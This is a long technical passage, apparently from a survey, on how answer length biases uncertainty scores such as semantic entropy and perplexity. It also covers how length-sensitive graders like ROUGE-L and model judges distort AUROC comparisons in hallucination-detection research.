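The weight can be the probability of the whole answer, exp(−S(y)); its length-normalized version, exp(−S(y)/n), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities; or 1 for every answer.

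Papers that report semantic entropy don't all use the same weights. Kuhn and colleagues defined the score with whole-answer probabilities and length-normalized them "in some cases". Farquhar and colleagues used length-normalized weights for their main results. For all their GPT-4 results, they used a count-based version called discrete semantic entropy because GPT-4 didn't expose token probabilities at the time.

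Later papers also differ in how they compute semantic entropy. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines it with whole-answer probabilities. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) uses length-normalized weights and treats high entropy as a sign of varied ideas instead of likely error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses counts and divides the entropy by log k, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

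The choice of weights can greatly change the result. Suppose a model is evenly split between two meanings. It expresses the first in 5 short wordings of 2 tokens, each with probability 0.10, and the second in 500 long wordings of 12 tokens, each with probability 0.001. The true semantic entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Suppose the program samples ten answers and gets five different wordings of each meaning.

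| Weight | Short wording | Long wording | Share of the short meaning | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | 0.10 | 0.001 | 99% | 0.06 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.32 | 0.56 | 36% | 0.65 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |

With whole-answer probabilities, the model looks almost certain of the short meaning because the five short wordings account for all of that meaning's probability, while the five long ones account for only 1% of theirs. The calculation leaves out the other 495 long wordings, which account for the remaining 99%.

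More samples may not help. If the program adds a weight for every sample, including repeats, likely wordings come up more often and also get more weight each time. However many samples the program takes, the expected weight of a meaning is proportional to the sum of its squared wording probabilities, which is 0.05 for the short meaning and 0.0005 for the long one. Counting each distinct wording only once would give the right answer with enough samples, but it would take about 2,300 to see 90% of the long wordings.

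Length-normalized weights come much closer to the true value in this example, but they are no longer the probabilities with which the model sampled the answers. A given long wording comes up once in a thousand samples and a given short one once in ten, yet the long wording gets 1.8 times the weight because its average token is more predictable. The samples already reflect how often the model expresses each meaning, so these weights act like counts with a preference for predictable wording, though a fairly mild one here.

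This may explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that length-normalized weights and counts performed about equally well. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) also found little difference between probability weights and counts across 18 combinations of models and datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.610 for semantic entropy and 0.612 for its counting form.

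The entropy formula matters as well. Kuhn and colleagues estimated semantic entropy by averaging over the groups found:

$$SE \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i \mid x)$$

This formula doesn't rescale the group probabilities to sum to one. In the example, whole-answer probabilities add up to 0.5 and 0.005 for the two groups, so the estimate is 3.00 nats. This makes the model look far too uncertain, whereas the same weights made it look almost certain earlier. Length-normalized weights add up to 1.58 and 2.81, which gives −0.75 nats, even though entropy can't be negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the rescaling step because length normalization could push the group "probabilities" above one.

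The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues call unbiased weights every group equally, however many samples fall into it. For the earlier question about Scotland's capital, with its 0.9 to 0.1 split over meanings, it gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33, even when the probabilities are exact.

Counting doesn't use token probabilities, so it avoids all these problems with weights, but it is noisy for small samples. Ten answers from the evenly split model divide five and five only a quarter of the time, and the average entropy over all possible splits is 0.64 nats, slightly below the true value. Counting also uses the groups the entailment test produces as they are, so it can't correct a length effect in the grouping.

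### When a longer answer doesn't match a shorter one

When asked for Australia's capital, a model might answer "Canberra" or "Canberra, which has a population of 450,000". The longer answer entails the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't entail the longer one because it doesn't include the population. The two-way rule therefore puts them in different groups. Each additional claim can create another mismatch, so models that elaborate tend to get higher semantic entropy.

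Pishehvar and colleagues ran into this problem while testing semantic entropy as a signal for passing questions to a larger model. When they asked a small model for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added false details, such as a wrong region or made-up statistics. Nearly all the answers agreed on the capital, but the normalized entropy was 1.0, its maximum.

The high entropy is a false alarm if the grader checks only the capital and marks these answers correct, but a useful warning if the grader checks every claim and marks them wrong.

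True details can also cause a mismatch. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model said the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable, whereas ordinary predictive entropy did not flag it.

A difference in length can lower the similarity score between two answers even when neither adds information. Hoche and colleagues ran entailment models on 1,000 pairs, each matching a short correct answer with a much longer one. In their example, both answers name Paris as the French capital, one in three words and the other in eight. The mean similarity was 0.29 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. For 1,000 pairs of a full sentence and a bare name, it was 0.27.

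Entailment models can also struggle with more complex text. Tan and colleagues asked three people to label 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical problems, such as using household objects in unusual ways. The accuracy of six entailment models ranged from 47% to 78%, well below what Kuhn and colleagues found for short answers. The people judged 29 pairs not to match, so a program that rejected every pair would have scored 53%, the same as two of the models and higher than one other. The sample is small and the task differs in more than length, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from longer text.

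### Extracting the answer before grouping

Pishehvar and colleagues solved the Canberra problem by reducing each sample to a short final answer before testing for entailment. Their program extracts either a number or the last sentence, depending on the task. As long as it extracts the right text, added explanations no longer split the groups.

Extraction can replace a length bias with a position bias. The last-sentence rule works only if the answer comes at the end. If a sample opens with "The capital is Canberra" and closes with an invented population figure, the program would compare the population figure instead of the capital. A first-sentence rule would fail when the reasoning comes before the conclusion.

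Even successful extraction discards information. If the user sees the full answer but the program compares only the capital, the score doesn't reflect false details in the rest of the answer. Extraction also leaves the weights unchanged if the program still uses the probability of the original text, so a long explanation still lowers the weight of its answer. Pishehvar and colleagues avoided this by counting answers instead of weighting them by probability.

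They also found that wrapping each answer in a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" lowered the entailment probabilities, even for nearly identical answers, and raised the entropy. They attribute this to the entailment model's training data, which didn't contain such templates. Kuhn and colleagues had included the question to help the model understand short answers, so the model may need the question but still perform badly with some ways of presenting it.

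### Learning which answers state the same fact

Hoche and colleagues replaced the entailment test with a model trained to recognize factual equivalence, which is whether two answers give the same fact in response to the question. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had a larger model label each one correct or incorrect. They then trained a text encoder, which turns text into a vector, on sets of two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. Training moved the vectors of the correct answers closer together and the vector of the incorrect one further away. Since the correct answers could differ in length, the encoder had to learn to ignore the extra words.

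A program groups answers whose vectors have a similarity above 0.5. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy with each test on three sets of text questions, and the mean over all 18 model-dataset combinations, half of which used image questions.

| Dataset | Entailment test | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
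| Mean of all 18 combinations | 0.610 | 0.726 |

The encoder is also faster because it processes each answer once instead of comparing answers in pairs. With 20 samples, this reduced the time per question from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds.

The gains may be smaller against a baseline whose entailment test works well. Farquhar and colleagues reported a mean AUROC of 0.790 on their own datasets with GPT-3.5 judging entailment, and Kuhn and colleagues reported 0.83 on TriviaQA. The models, prompts and graders differ, so these values aren't directly comparable, but they suggest the entailment test in the new comparison was unusually weak on TriviaQA.

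General-purpose text encoders aren't a safe substitute, because they can make the opposite mistake and rate answers as similar when they disagree. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, a general encoder still gave the original and changed versions a mean similarity of 0.91. Grouping by that similarity would hide disagreement between long answers that share most of their words.

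The trained encoder relies on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a river in France", to which "the Seine" and "the Loire" are both correct. Because of this assumption, the encoder may also miss a false detail in an answer whose main fact is right. Like extraction, the encoder works best when a question has one target fact.

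### When every long answer forms its own group

The best evidence for semantic entropy comes from short answers. In Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments, the prompt asked for a single brief sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for length-normalized predictive entropy. In Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, ten samples formed an average of 1.9 groups when the model's answer was correct and 3.9 when it was wrong. Both averages are well below the maximum of ten, so the score had room to vary.

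Two sampled biographies belong in the same group only if they agree on every claim. If they have a 90% chance of agreeing on each claim, independently of the others, they match 59% of the time with five claims and 12% with twenty. With fifty claims, the chance is 0.5%, and ten samples will usually form ten groups.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes both samples cover the same claims. Farquhar and colleagues found that when they regenerated sentences in a biography, one sample might describe the person's family and another their profession. This variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, not necessarily about the facts.

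When each of k samples forms its own group, the entropy computed from group counts is log k, which is 2.30 nats for ten samples and 1.61 for five. This is the maximum, so a biography with one doubtful date gets the same score as one that is mostly invented. Taking more samples raises the maximum, but the two scores stay equal if the new samples also form their own groups. Dividing by log k only rescales the maximum to 1.

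Whole-answer probabilities can have the opposite effect. Suppose ten sampled paragraphs all contradict one another, and each has an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token. One paragraph has 100 tokens and the other nine have 110 each, so the total surprisal is 50 nats for the shorter paragraph and 55 for each of the others. The shorter paragraph gets 94% of the weight, and the semantic entropy is only 0.34 nats. Length-normalized weights and counts both give 2.30 nats. The ten-token difference makes the model look fairly certain even though no two samples agree.

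Uncertainty scores that don't group answers by meaning can also saturate. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) measure how far apart the vectors of sampled answers are and add a term based on the average of 1 − p(y | x). For long answers, this term is close to its maximum regardless of what the answers contain. Lau and colleagues also discuss length-normalized versions for long text.

Extraction can't solve the problem for a biography, because no single phrase is the answer. The program has to score smaller parts of the text.

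### Scoring one claim at a time

Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. They used another prompt to split the text into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, they generated six questions that the claim could answer and asked GPT-4 each question three times, requesting as few words as possible. They then computed semantic entropy for each question from how often each meaning appeared among the three new answers and the original claim, and averaged the entropies over the six questions.

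Discrete semantic entropy detected false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 to judge whether each claim was true, although one of them was slightly more accurate than semantic entropy once the system rejected more than 20% of the claims. Farquhar and colleagues identify the generated questions as the main source of errors, because they sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim.

This procedure replaces one long comparison with many short ones, so adding claims to a biography doesn't automatically raise each claim's score. But the prompt for each new answer includes the biography up to that point, so an early mistake can still influence the answers used to check a later claim.

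For these comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues also relaxed the entailment test so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. "Canberra" then matches "Canberra, founded in 1913", but "Canberra, founded in 1913" and "Canberra, population 450,000" still don't match, because neither entails the other. The grouping therefore depends on the order of the samples. If "Canberra" comes first, both longer answers can join its group, but if one of the longer answers comes first, the other starts a new group.

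The method takes considerable computation. Six questions with three answers each make 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography of seven claims. The program must also split the text, write the questions and test for entailment.

### Clustering long texts

In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work by splitting only some sentences. They sampled five biographies for each of 500 people and five answers to each of 380 prompts from LongFact, which covers 38 topics. They correlated each uncertainty score with FActScore, which measures the share of a text's individual facts that a reference source supports. A useful uncertainty score should have a strong negative correlation with FActScore.

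| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | Splitting every sentence | AGSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Qwen2.5 32B | −0.246 | −0.517 | −0.645 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 70B | −0.242 | −0.239 | −0.339 |
| LongFact, Qwen2.5 32B | −0.131 | −0.255 | −0.291 |
| LongFact, Llama 3 70B | −0.032 | −0.128 | −0.175 |

Semantic entropy correlated only weakly with factual accuracy, and hardly at all for Llama on LongFact. Saturation would produce such weak correlations, but so would a poor entailment test. AGSC did better in all four cases, although its correlations on LongFact were still weak.

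AGSC checks each sentence of the first sampled text against the other four texts. If the entailment model mostly predicts entailment or contradiction, AGSC scores the sentence as it stands. If the model mostly predicts "neutral", AGSC splits the sentence into separate facts when the probabilities of entailment and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, and otherwise skips it as irrelevant.

Between 40% and 70% of sentences were classified as neutral, so how AGSC treats them affects much of the text. Without the selective treatment of neutral sentences, the correlation for GPT-4.1 mini's biographies weakened from −0.708 to −0.512. AGSC also took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence.

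However, skipping neutral sentences can hide errors. If one sample contains a made-up award that the others never mention, the others neither support nor contradict it. The entailment model may then classify the sentence as neutral, with similar probabilities for entailment and contradiction, and the program would skip it. Luo and colleagues warn that their method can skip false content, especially in medical or legal text, which a general entailment model doesn't handle well.

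The length of a comparison text can also affect how much support a sentence appears to have. The program divides each comparison text into overlapping chunks and keeps the one that most strongly supports the sentence. A longer text has more chunks, so it is more likely to produce a high support score by chance.

The final step groups the sentences and facts by topic. Each unit h can belong partly to several topics, with memberships γ that add up to one. M with the subscript t is the total membership of topic t, and U(h) is the uncertainty of the unit. Luo and colleagues average the uncertainty within each topic, then weight each topic by its total membership:

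$$U = \sum_t \frac{M_t}{\sum_s M_s}\left(\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_h \gamma_{h,t}\,U(h)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h U(h)$$

Here N is the number of units in the first text. The second equality holds because the factors of M with the subscript t cancel and each unit's memberships sum to one. Under the published formulas, topic clustering therefore has no effect and the result is a plain average. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing clustering weakened the LongFact correlation for GPT-4.1 mini from −0.370 to −0.204. Either their code differs from the formulas or something else caused the change, so the evidence for topic clustering is weaker than the evidence for selective splitting.

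A plain average also brings back dilution. If 19 facts have an uncertainty of 0.05 and one has 0.95, the average is 0.095, which hides the doubtful fact that splitting the text had located.

### When all the samples agree on a wrong answer

For short answers, semantic entropy can fall to its minimum of zero, which happens whenever all the samples have the same meaning, however they are weighted. Ma and colleagues found that in some datasets, nearly half of the questions whose samples all shared one meaning had wrong answers. Counting and extraction can't help with these questions, because the samples contain no disagreement to measure.

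Ma and colleagues replaced the answer probabilities with the model's logits, the raw values it converts into probabilities. Among questions whose answers all fell into a single group, this raised the AUROC from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.67 for two models on two datasets. Their score averages the logits over the tokens of each answer, so an uncertain name still counts for less in a longer sentence.

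## When length is evidence of error and when it distorts evaluation

On many tasks, long answers are wrong more often than short ones. An uncertainty score that rises with length may reflect this difference, in which case removing the trend also removes information about errors. But length can also bias the grader that labels the answers, which makes some scores look better than they are.

### Wrong answers tend to be longer

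The evidence that length signals error is clearest for reasoning models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compared the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to six sets of math problems. Short responses were much more likely to be correct, and the trend was strongest beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong because the models ran out of room, but even among finished responses, longer ones were wrong more often.

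Braun and colleagues found the same tendency on four benchmarks, where the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. The lengths of wrong and correct traces overlapped heavily, so length was informative on average but unreliable for any single answer.

Other signals can predict errors only because they correlate with length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.807 for detecting wrong answers. Subtracting the part of the count that length could predict lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Length also carried over to new datasets less well than any other signal the paper measured, so a cutoff such as 8,000 tokens that works on one set of problems may fail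 on another.

Part of the link comes from the difficulty of the problems. *Score × Decoder* (2026) gives an example of how much a mix of easy and hard questions can inflate a score's correlation with correctness. For one chat model, a score based on the unnormalized probability of the answer had a correlation of 0.493 with correctness, which fell to 0.236 and then to 0.154 as the easier questions were removed. Normalization didn't help. The correlation for perplexity was negative (−0.148) even with all the questions included, because the chat model wrote wrong answers fluently and fluent answers score well on perplexity.

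### What normalization removes

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, measured how much dividing by length lowers AUROC when length is informative. Their method, also called TokUR, makes small random changes to a model's weights, measures each token's uncertainty across the altered versions and adds it up over the solution. They compared it with log-probabilities and with a baseline that treats longer solutions as less certain. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.2 1B on three sets of math problems, from easiest to hardest.

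| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 0.737 | 0.794 | 0.826 |
| Length-normalized score | 0.690 | 0.554 | 0.538 |
| TokUR, summed | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| TokUR, length-normalized | 0.709 | 0.571 | 0.562 |
| Length alone | 0.657 | 0.763 | 0.787 |

On the two harder sets, both scores were only slightly better than guessing after normalization. Length alone came within 0.05 of the best score on each, so most of the summed scores' signal there came from length. On GSM8K the token probabilities contributed more, and even the normalized scores did better than length alone.

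Normalization had the opposite effect on two other scores, Self-Certainty and the token confidence from *Deep Think with Confidence*. On MATH500, it raised the AUROC of Self-Certainty from 0.238 to 0.712. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the role of normalization depends on the method, but the difference arises because both scores give every token a positive confidence, so adding them up makes longer solutions look more certain. Reversing the sign of the summed Self-Certainty score gives an AUROC of 0.762, almost exactly the 0.763 that length achieves alone, so the summed score was little more than a token count with the wrong sign.

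Zhang and colleagues did normalize TokUR when they used it to weight votes among several solutions to the same problem. Problem difficulty is the same for all of those solutions, so length is probably weaker evidence of which one is right.

### When length stands in for the prompt or the model

Length can predict errors across a whole dataset because it reflects the kind of question the model received. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, using three prompts per image: describe all findings, answer yes or no about one specific finding, and list the conditions that could explain the image (a differential diagnosis). A program compared the 15,408 outputs with the findings on record and marked an output as a hallucination if it invented a finding or left one out.

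Length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 over all the outputs, and 0.898 for Gemini 3 Flash. But the prompts differed greatly in both length and error rate:

| Gemini 3 Flash | Mean length (characters) | Outputs with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 187 | 20.8% |
| Description of all findings | 1,229 | 95.7% |
| Differential diagnosis | 1,834 | 97.2% |

These rates imply that a detector based only on which prompt the model received would reach an AUROC of about 0.91, slightly better than one based on length.

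Length was less useful within a single type of prompt. Its AUROC was 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449, no better than guessing, for yes-or-no questions. It was still 0.789 for differential diagnoses, but there length may mostly have identified which model produced the output. BiomedCLIP, which matches images to a fixed list of findings instead of writing reports, averaged only 128 characters per output and produced about two-thirds of the error-free outputs for this prompt. Knowing only whether an output came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUROC of about 0.77.

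Wang and Li suggest sending outputs above a certain length to a person, and 745 characters was the best cutoff on their data. If a hospital used one model for both short questions and full reports, this rule would mostly send people the full reports. That might be sensible, since nearly all of them contained errors, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which reports to trust.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores on three small open-weight models. One of its four datasets, RAGTruth, contains summaries, answers and descriptions based on supplied material. Human annotators had marked every passage that the material contradicted or didn't support. A response with even one marked passage counted as a hallucination, so longer responses had more chances to fail. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination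 rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. A constant risk per token could produce this rise if the longest responses were about six times as long as the shortest. The mix of tasks could also contribute, if some tasks call for longer responses and cause more errors.

Token count outperformed all 46 uncertainty scores for this model, with an AUROC of 0.75. Within each fifth of answers by length, its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, because answers in the same fifth have similar token counts.

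The performance of the uncertainty scores did not vary consistently with answer length. For Mistral 7B, the summed score stayed useful in every fifth, but for both Llama 2 models it was close to chance or worse. A score based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, improved from 0.50 in some fifths to 0.77 in others as Llama 2 13B's answers got longer, but showed no such trend for Mistral. Knowing that long answers are riskier therefore isn't enough to predict how well a particular score will work on them.

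*UMAS* (2026) reports a similar drop for systems in which several language models work together. Across 20 settings, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.663 overall and 0.560 among answers of similar length. Adding the paper's own score, which is built from log-probabilities, to a prediction from length raised the AUROC by an average of 0.056, so length didn't explain all of the score's performance. Dividing the log-probabilities by length still made the score worse.

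### Three demands on a score

People who want a score to be "unbiased by length" may mean any of three things:

- Length independence: the score has the same distribution for short and long answers.
- Conditional independence: the score has the same distribution for short and long correct answers, and the same distribution for short and long wrong answers.
- Equal risk: a given score means the same probability of error at every length.

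Research on fairness in machine learning applies the same conditions to groups of people, under the names independence, separation and sufficiency. When error rates differ by length, no useful score can meet all three. Even a score that separates wrong from correct answers perfectly would fail length independence.

Suppose a system produces 100 short answers, 20 of them wrong, and 100 long answers, 50 of them wrong. A score marks each answer as doubtful or safe, and the system withholds the doubtful ones. The table compares three invented scores, each of which meets one of the demands. Each cell lists the value for short answers first, then the value for long answers.

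| Demand met | Answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Error rate of withheld answers | Error rate of shown answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length independence | 40% / 40% | 85% / 70% | 29% / 10% | 43% / 88% | 5% / 25% |
| Conditional independence | 32% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 80% | 6% / 20% |
| Equal risk | 20% / 80% | 60% / 96% | 10% / 64% | 60% / 60% | 10% / 10% |

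Length independence rules out equal risk here because the overall error rate is 20% for short answers and 50% for long ones. If the same share of short and long answers were "doubtful", and "doubtful" and "safe" each carried the same risk at both lengths, the two rates would be equal.

Bayes' rule shows why conditional independence also conflicts with equal risk. For a score u and a length ℓ,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid u, \ell)}{P(\text{correct} \mid u, \ell)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \ell)}{P(\text{correct} \mid \ell)} \times \frac{P(u \mid \text{wrong}, \ell)}{P(u \mid \text{correct}, \ell)}$$

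Conditional independence makes the last fraction the same at every length. The fraction before it is 20/80 for short answers and 50/50 for long ones, so at any given score the odds of error are four times as high for a long answer. In the table, doubtful answers are wrong half the time when short (odds of 1 to 1) and 80% of the time when long (odds of 4 to 1).

Length independence and conditional independence also conflict, unless the score is useless. A useful score flags wrong answers as doubtful more often than correct ones. If it flags the same share of wrong answers at both lengths, and the same share of correct answers, it will flag a larger share of long answers because a larger share of them are wrong.

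A single abstention threshold can apply Chow's rule to every answer only if a score at that threshold corresponds to the same probability of error at every length. A score has length bias when this condition fails.

Equal risk can be unpopular with users, because the system in the example withholds 64% of the correct long answers but only 10% of the correct short ones. Equal risk also doesn't guarantee a good score. Using length as the score meets the condition trivially, since answers with the same score then have the same length, but it can't separate a correct answer from a wrong one of equal length.

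Many published tests of length bias don't check whether a score means the same risk at every length. The slopes that Vashurin and colleagues fitted test length independence, and the correlations that Gabriel and Wang computed after accounting for correctness test conditional independence. Agnimo and colleagues and *UMAS* report AUROC within groups of similar length, which tests neither of those properties nor whether risk is equal at a given score. It measures how well a score ranks answers within a group, but the same score can still mean different risks in different groups. For example, the conditional-independence score in the table separates wrong from correct answers equally well at both lengths, yet "doubtful" means a 50% risk for one group and 80% for the other.

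### How a grader's errors change the AUROC

All these tests also need correct labels. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out how grading errors affect the AUROC.

If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, they pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. The formula in the paper simplifies to

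$$A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both values are too low, but the better score still ranks first. The ranking stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1 and the sample is large enough.

The order can change if the grader's mistakes are related to the score. The measured AUROC is too high when the grader tends to fail correct answers that the score rates as uncertain, and too low when it tends to fail those rated as confident. Length can create either pattern because both the grader and the score can depend on it.

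For example, suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each are correct. Length then carries no information about errors, so its true AUROC is 0.5 (counting ties as half). Now suppose the grader marks 15 of the 25 correct long answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. The measured AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.66 for a score that increases with length, and falls to 0.34 for one that decreases with length.

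### Why word overlap penalizes complete sentences

ROUGE-L, a widely used grader, can make exactly this kind of mistake. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual version combines them into an F1 score:

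$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference is "Edinburgh", the answer "Edinburgh" has an F1 score of 1. "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 score is 0.29. With a common threshold of 0.3, the grader labels it wrong. A correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1) against a one-word reference, so a threshold of 0.3 allows at most five words. A threshold of 0.5, which several studies have used, allows at most three.

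Scoring by recall alone removes the penalty for extra words, but it also gives full marks to "Edinburgh or Glasgow" when only one city is correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several answers.

### How the choice of grader changes the ranking

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions from four datasets in "a single brief but complete sentence", then evaluated eight uncertainty methods with seven graders. Some graders measured word overlap, and some compared vectors that represent the meaning of each text. Two used a language model as a judge: AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether one text supports another, and Qwen2.5 72B with a grading prompt.

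Changing the grader changed the methods' ranking as well as their AUROCs. Probes (small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations), perplexity and the negative probability of the whole answer moved the most. Answer length, which Santilli and colleagues included as a baseline, was competitive with the other methods under the word-overlap and vector-based graders but came last under the model judges.

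Each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5 7B was judged by four people to find out which graders to trust. The two model judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall. ROUGE-L F1 favored short answers, and its best threshold varied between datasets. AlignScore separated correct from incorrect answers without any visible dependence on length.

Those results support the explanation that a shared length bias inflated some methods' scores, though the experiment didn't isolate length from the graders' other differences. Santilli and colleagues suggest the same bias may explain why an earlier benchmark ranked whole-answer probability so highly. They also point out that length is only one possible cause of such bias. Rare words, for example, could raise a model's uncertainty and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

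*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L F1, at a threshold of 0.3, against a GPT-4o mini judge. The table shows the mean AUROC over three question-answering datasets, with no example answers in the prompt. Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE → judge | Mistral 7B: ROUGE → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
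| Length-normalized predictive entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |

Under ROUGE, eRank was best for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral. Under the judge, semantic entropy was best for both. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower value. Relative to the original value, the drop is 31%. For Llama, three of the five methods did slightly or clearly better under the judge, so ROUGE doesn't inflate every method.

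Length bias fits the results for Eigenscore and eRank well. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and ROUGE marked answers longer than 100 tokens wrong whether or not they were correct. Length bias doesn't explain the fall for Mistral's perplexity, whose correlation with length was −0.42. A grader that fails long answers should make a score that decreases with length look worse. Either perplexity's relationship with length differed between the prompts used for the two measurements, or ROUGE shared some other bias with perplexity.

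Repeating text can also raise the AUROC. On one dataset, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the facts, raised the AUROC under ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Detectors that use only length

*The Illusion of Progress* also tested three detectors that ignore the content of the answers: the length of one answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of their lengths. The prompts in this test contained five example answers, and the judge supplied the labels.

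| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, average length scored within 0.02 of semantic entropy and clearly outperformed perplexity. For Llama, variation in length came almost as close to semantic entropy. Samples with very different lengths often contain different answers, so variation in length may work partly as a crude measure of disagreement.

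Length was thus a fairly good detector even with a model judge, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it ranked last. One likely reason is the difference in their prompts. Santilli and colleagues asked for a full sentence, which limits how much the lengths can vary. The examples in *The Illusion of Progress* encouraged short answers, and its judge labeled refusals as hallucinations. If a model usually answers with just a name but writes a sentence when it declines, length will identify the refusals. An abstention system doesn't need to detect these, because the model has already abstained.

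### Limits of model judges

A model judge avoids the crude penalty for extra words, but it still makes mistakes. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge found 95.7% of the errors, but the people accepted about a quarter of the answers it marked as errors. They accepted 60% of the answers that ROUGE marked as errors. The sample deliberately included many cases in which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the judge probably does better on typical answers.

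Judges can also do badly when most answers contain errors. Wang and Li compared their Gemini judge with human labels on 210 outputs about chest X-rays. People found no hallucination in 38 outputs, but the judge accepted only 4 of those. Its F1 score was still 0.907, because the other 172 outputs contained hallucinations and the judge caught all but one. Wang and Li attribute the judge's low chance-corrected agreement with people (a kappa of 0.15) to this imbalance. Even so, a judge that rejects almost everything provides few reliable examples of correct answers, which an AUROC needs. Their main source of labels was a keyword program, which agreed much better with people.

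Some graders favor long answers instead of short ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Two models answered 406 clinical scenarios with instructions to be concise, to answer normally or to be detailed. Between the concise and detailed versions, the median response grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose. The longer responses may have been more complete, but they also had more chances to match a point on the rubric. Such a grader reverses the bias, so a summed uncertainty score looks worse than it is, and an average uncertainty that falls with length looks better than it is.

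Software that extracts answers for grading can add its own bias. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the grader tried to match each response to a multiple-choice question with one of the options and counted any it couldn't match as wrong. Those unmatched responses tended to be longer, especially for Google's Gemma models. Part of the apparent link between length and error on such questions can therefore come from formatting.

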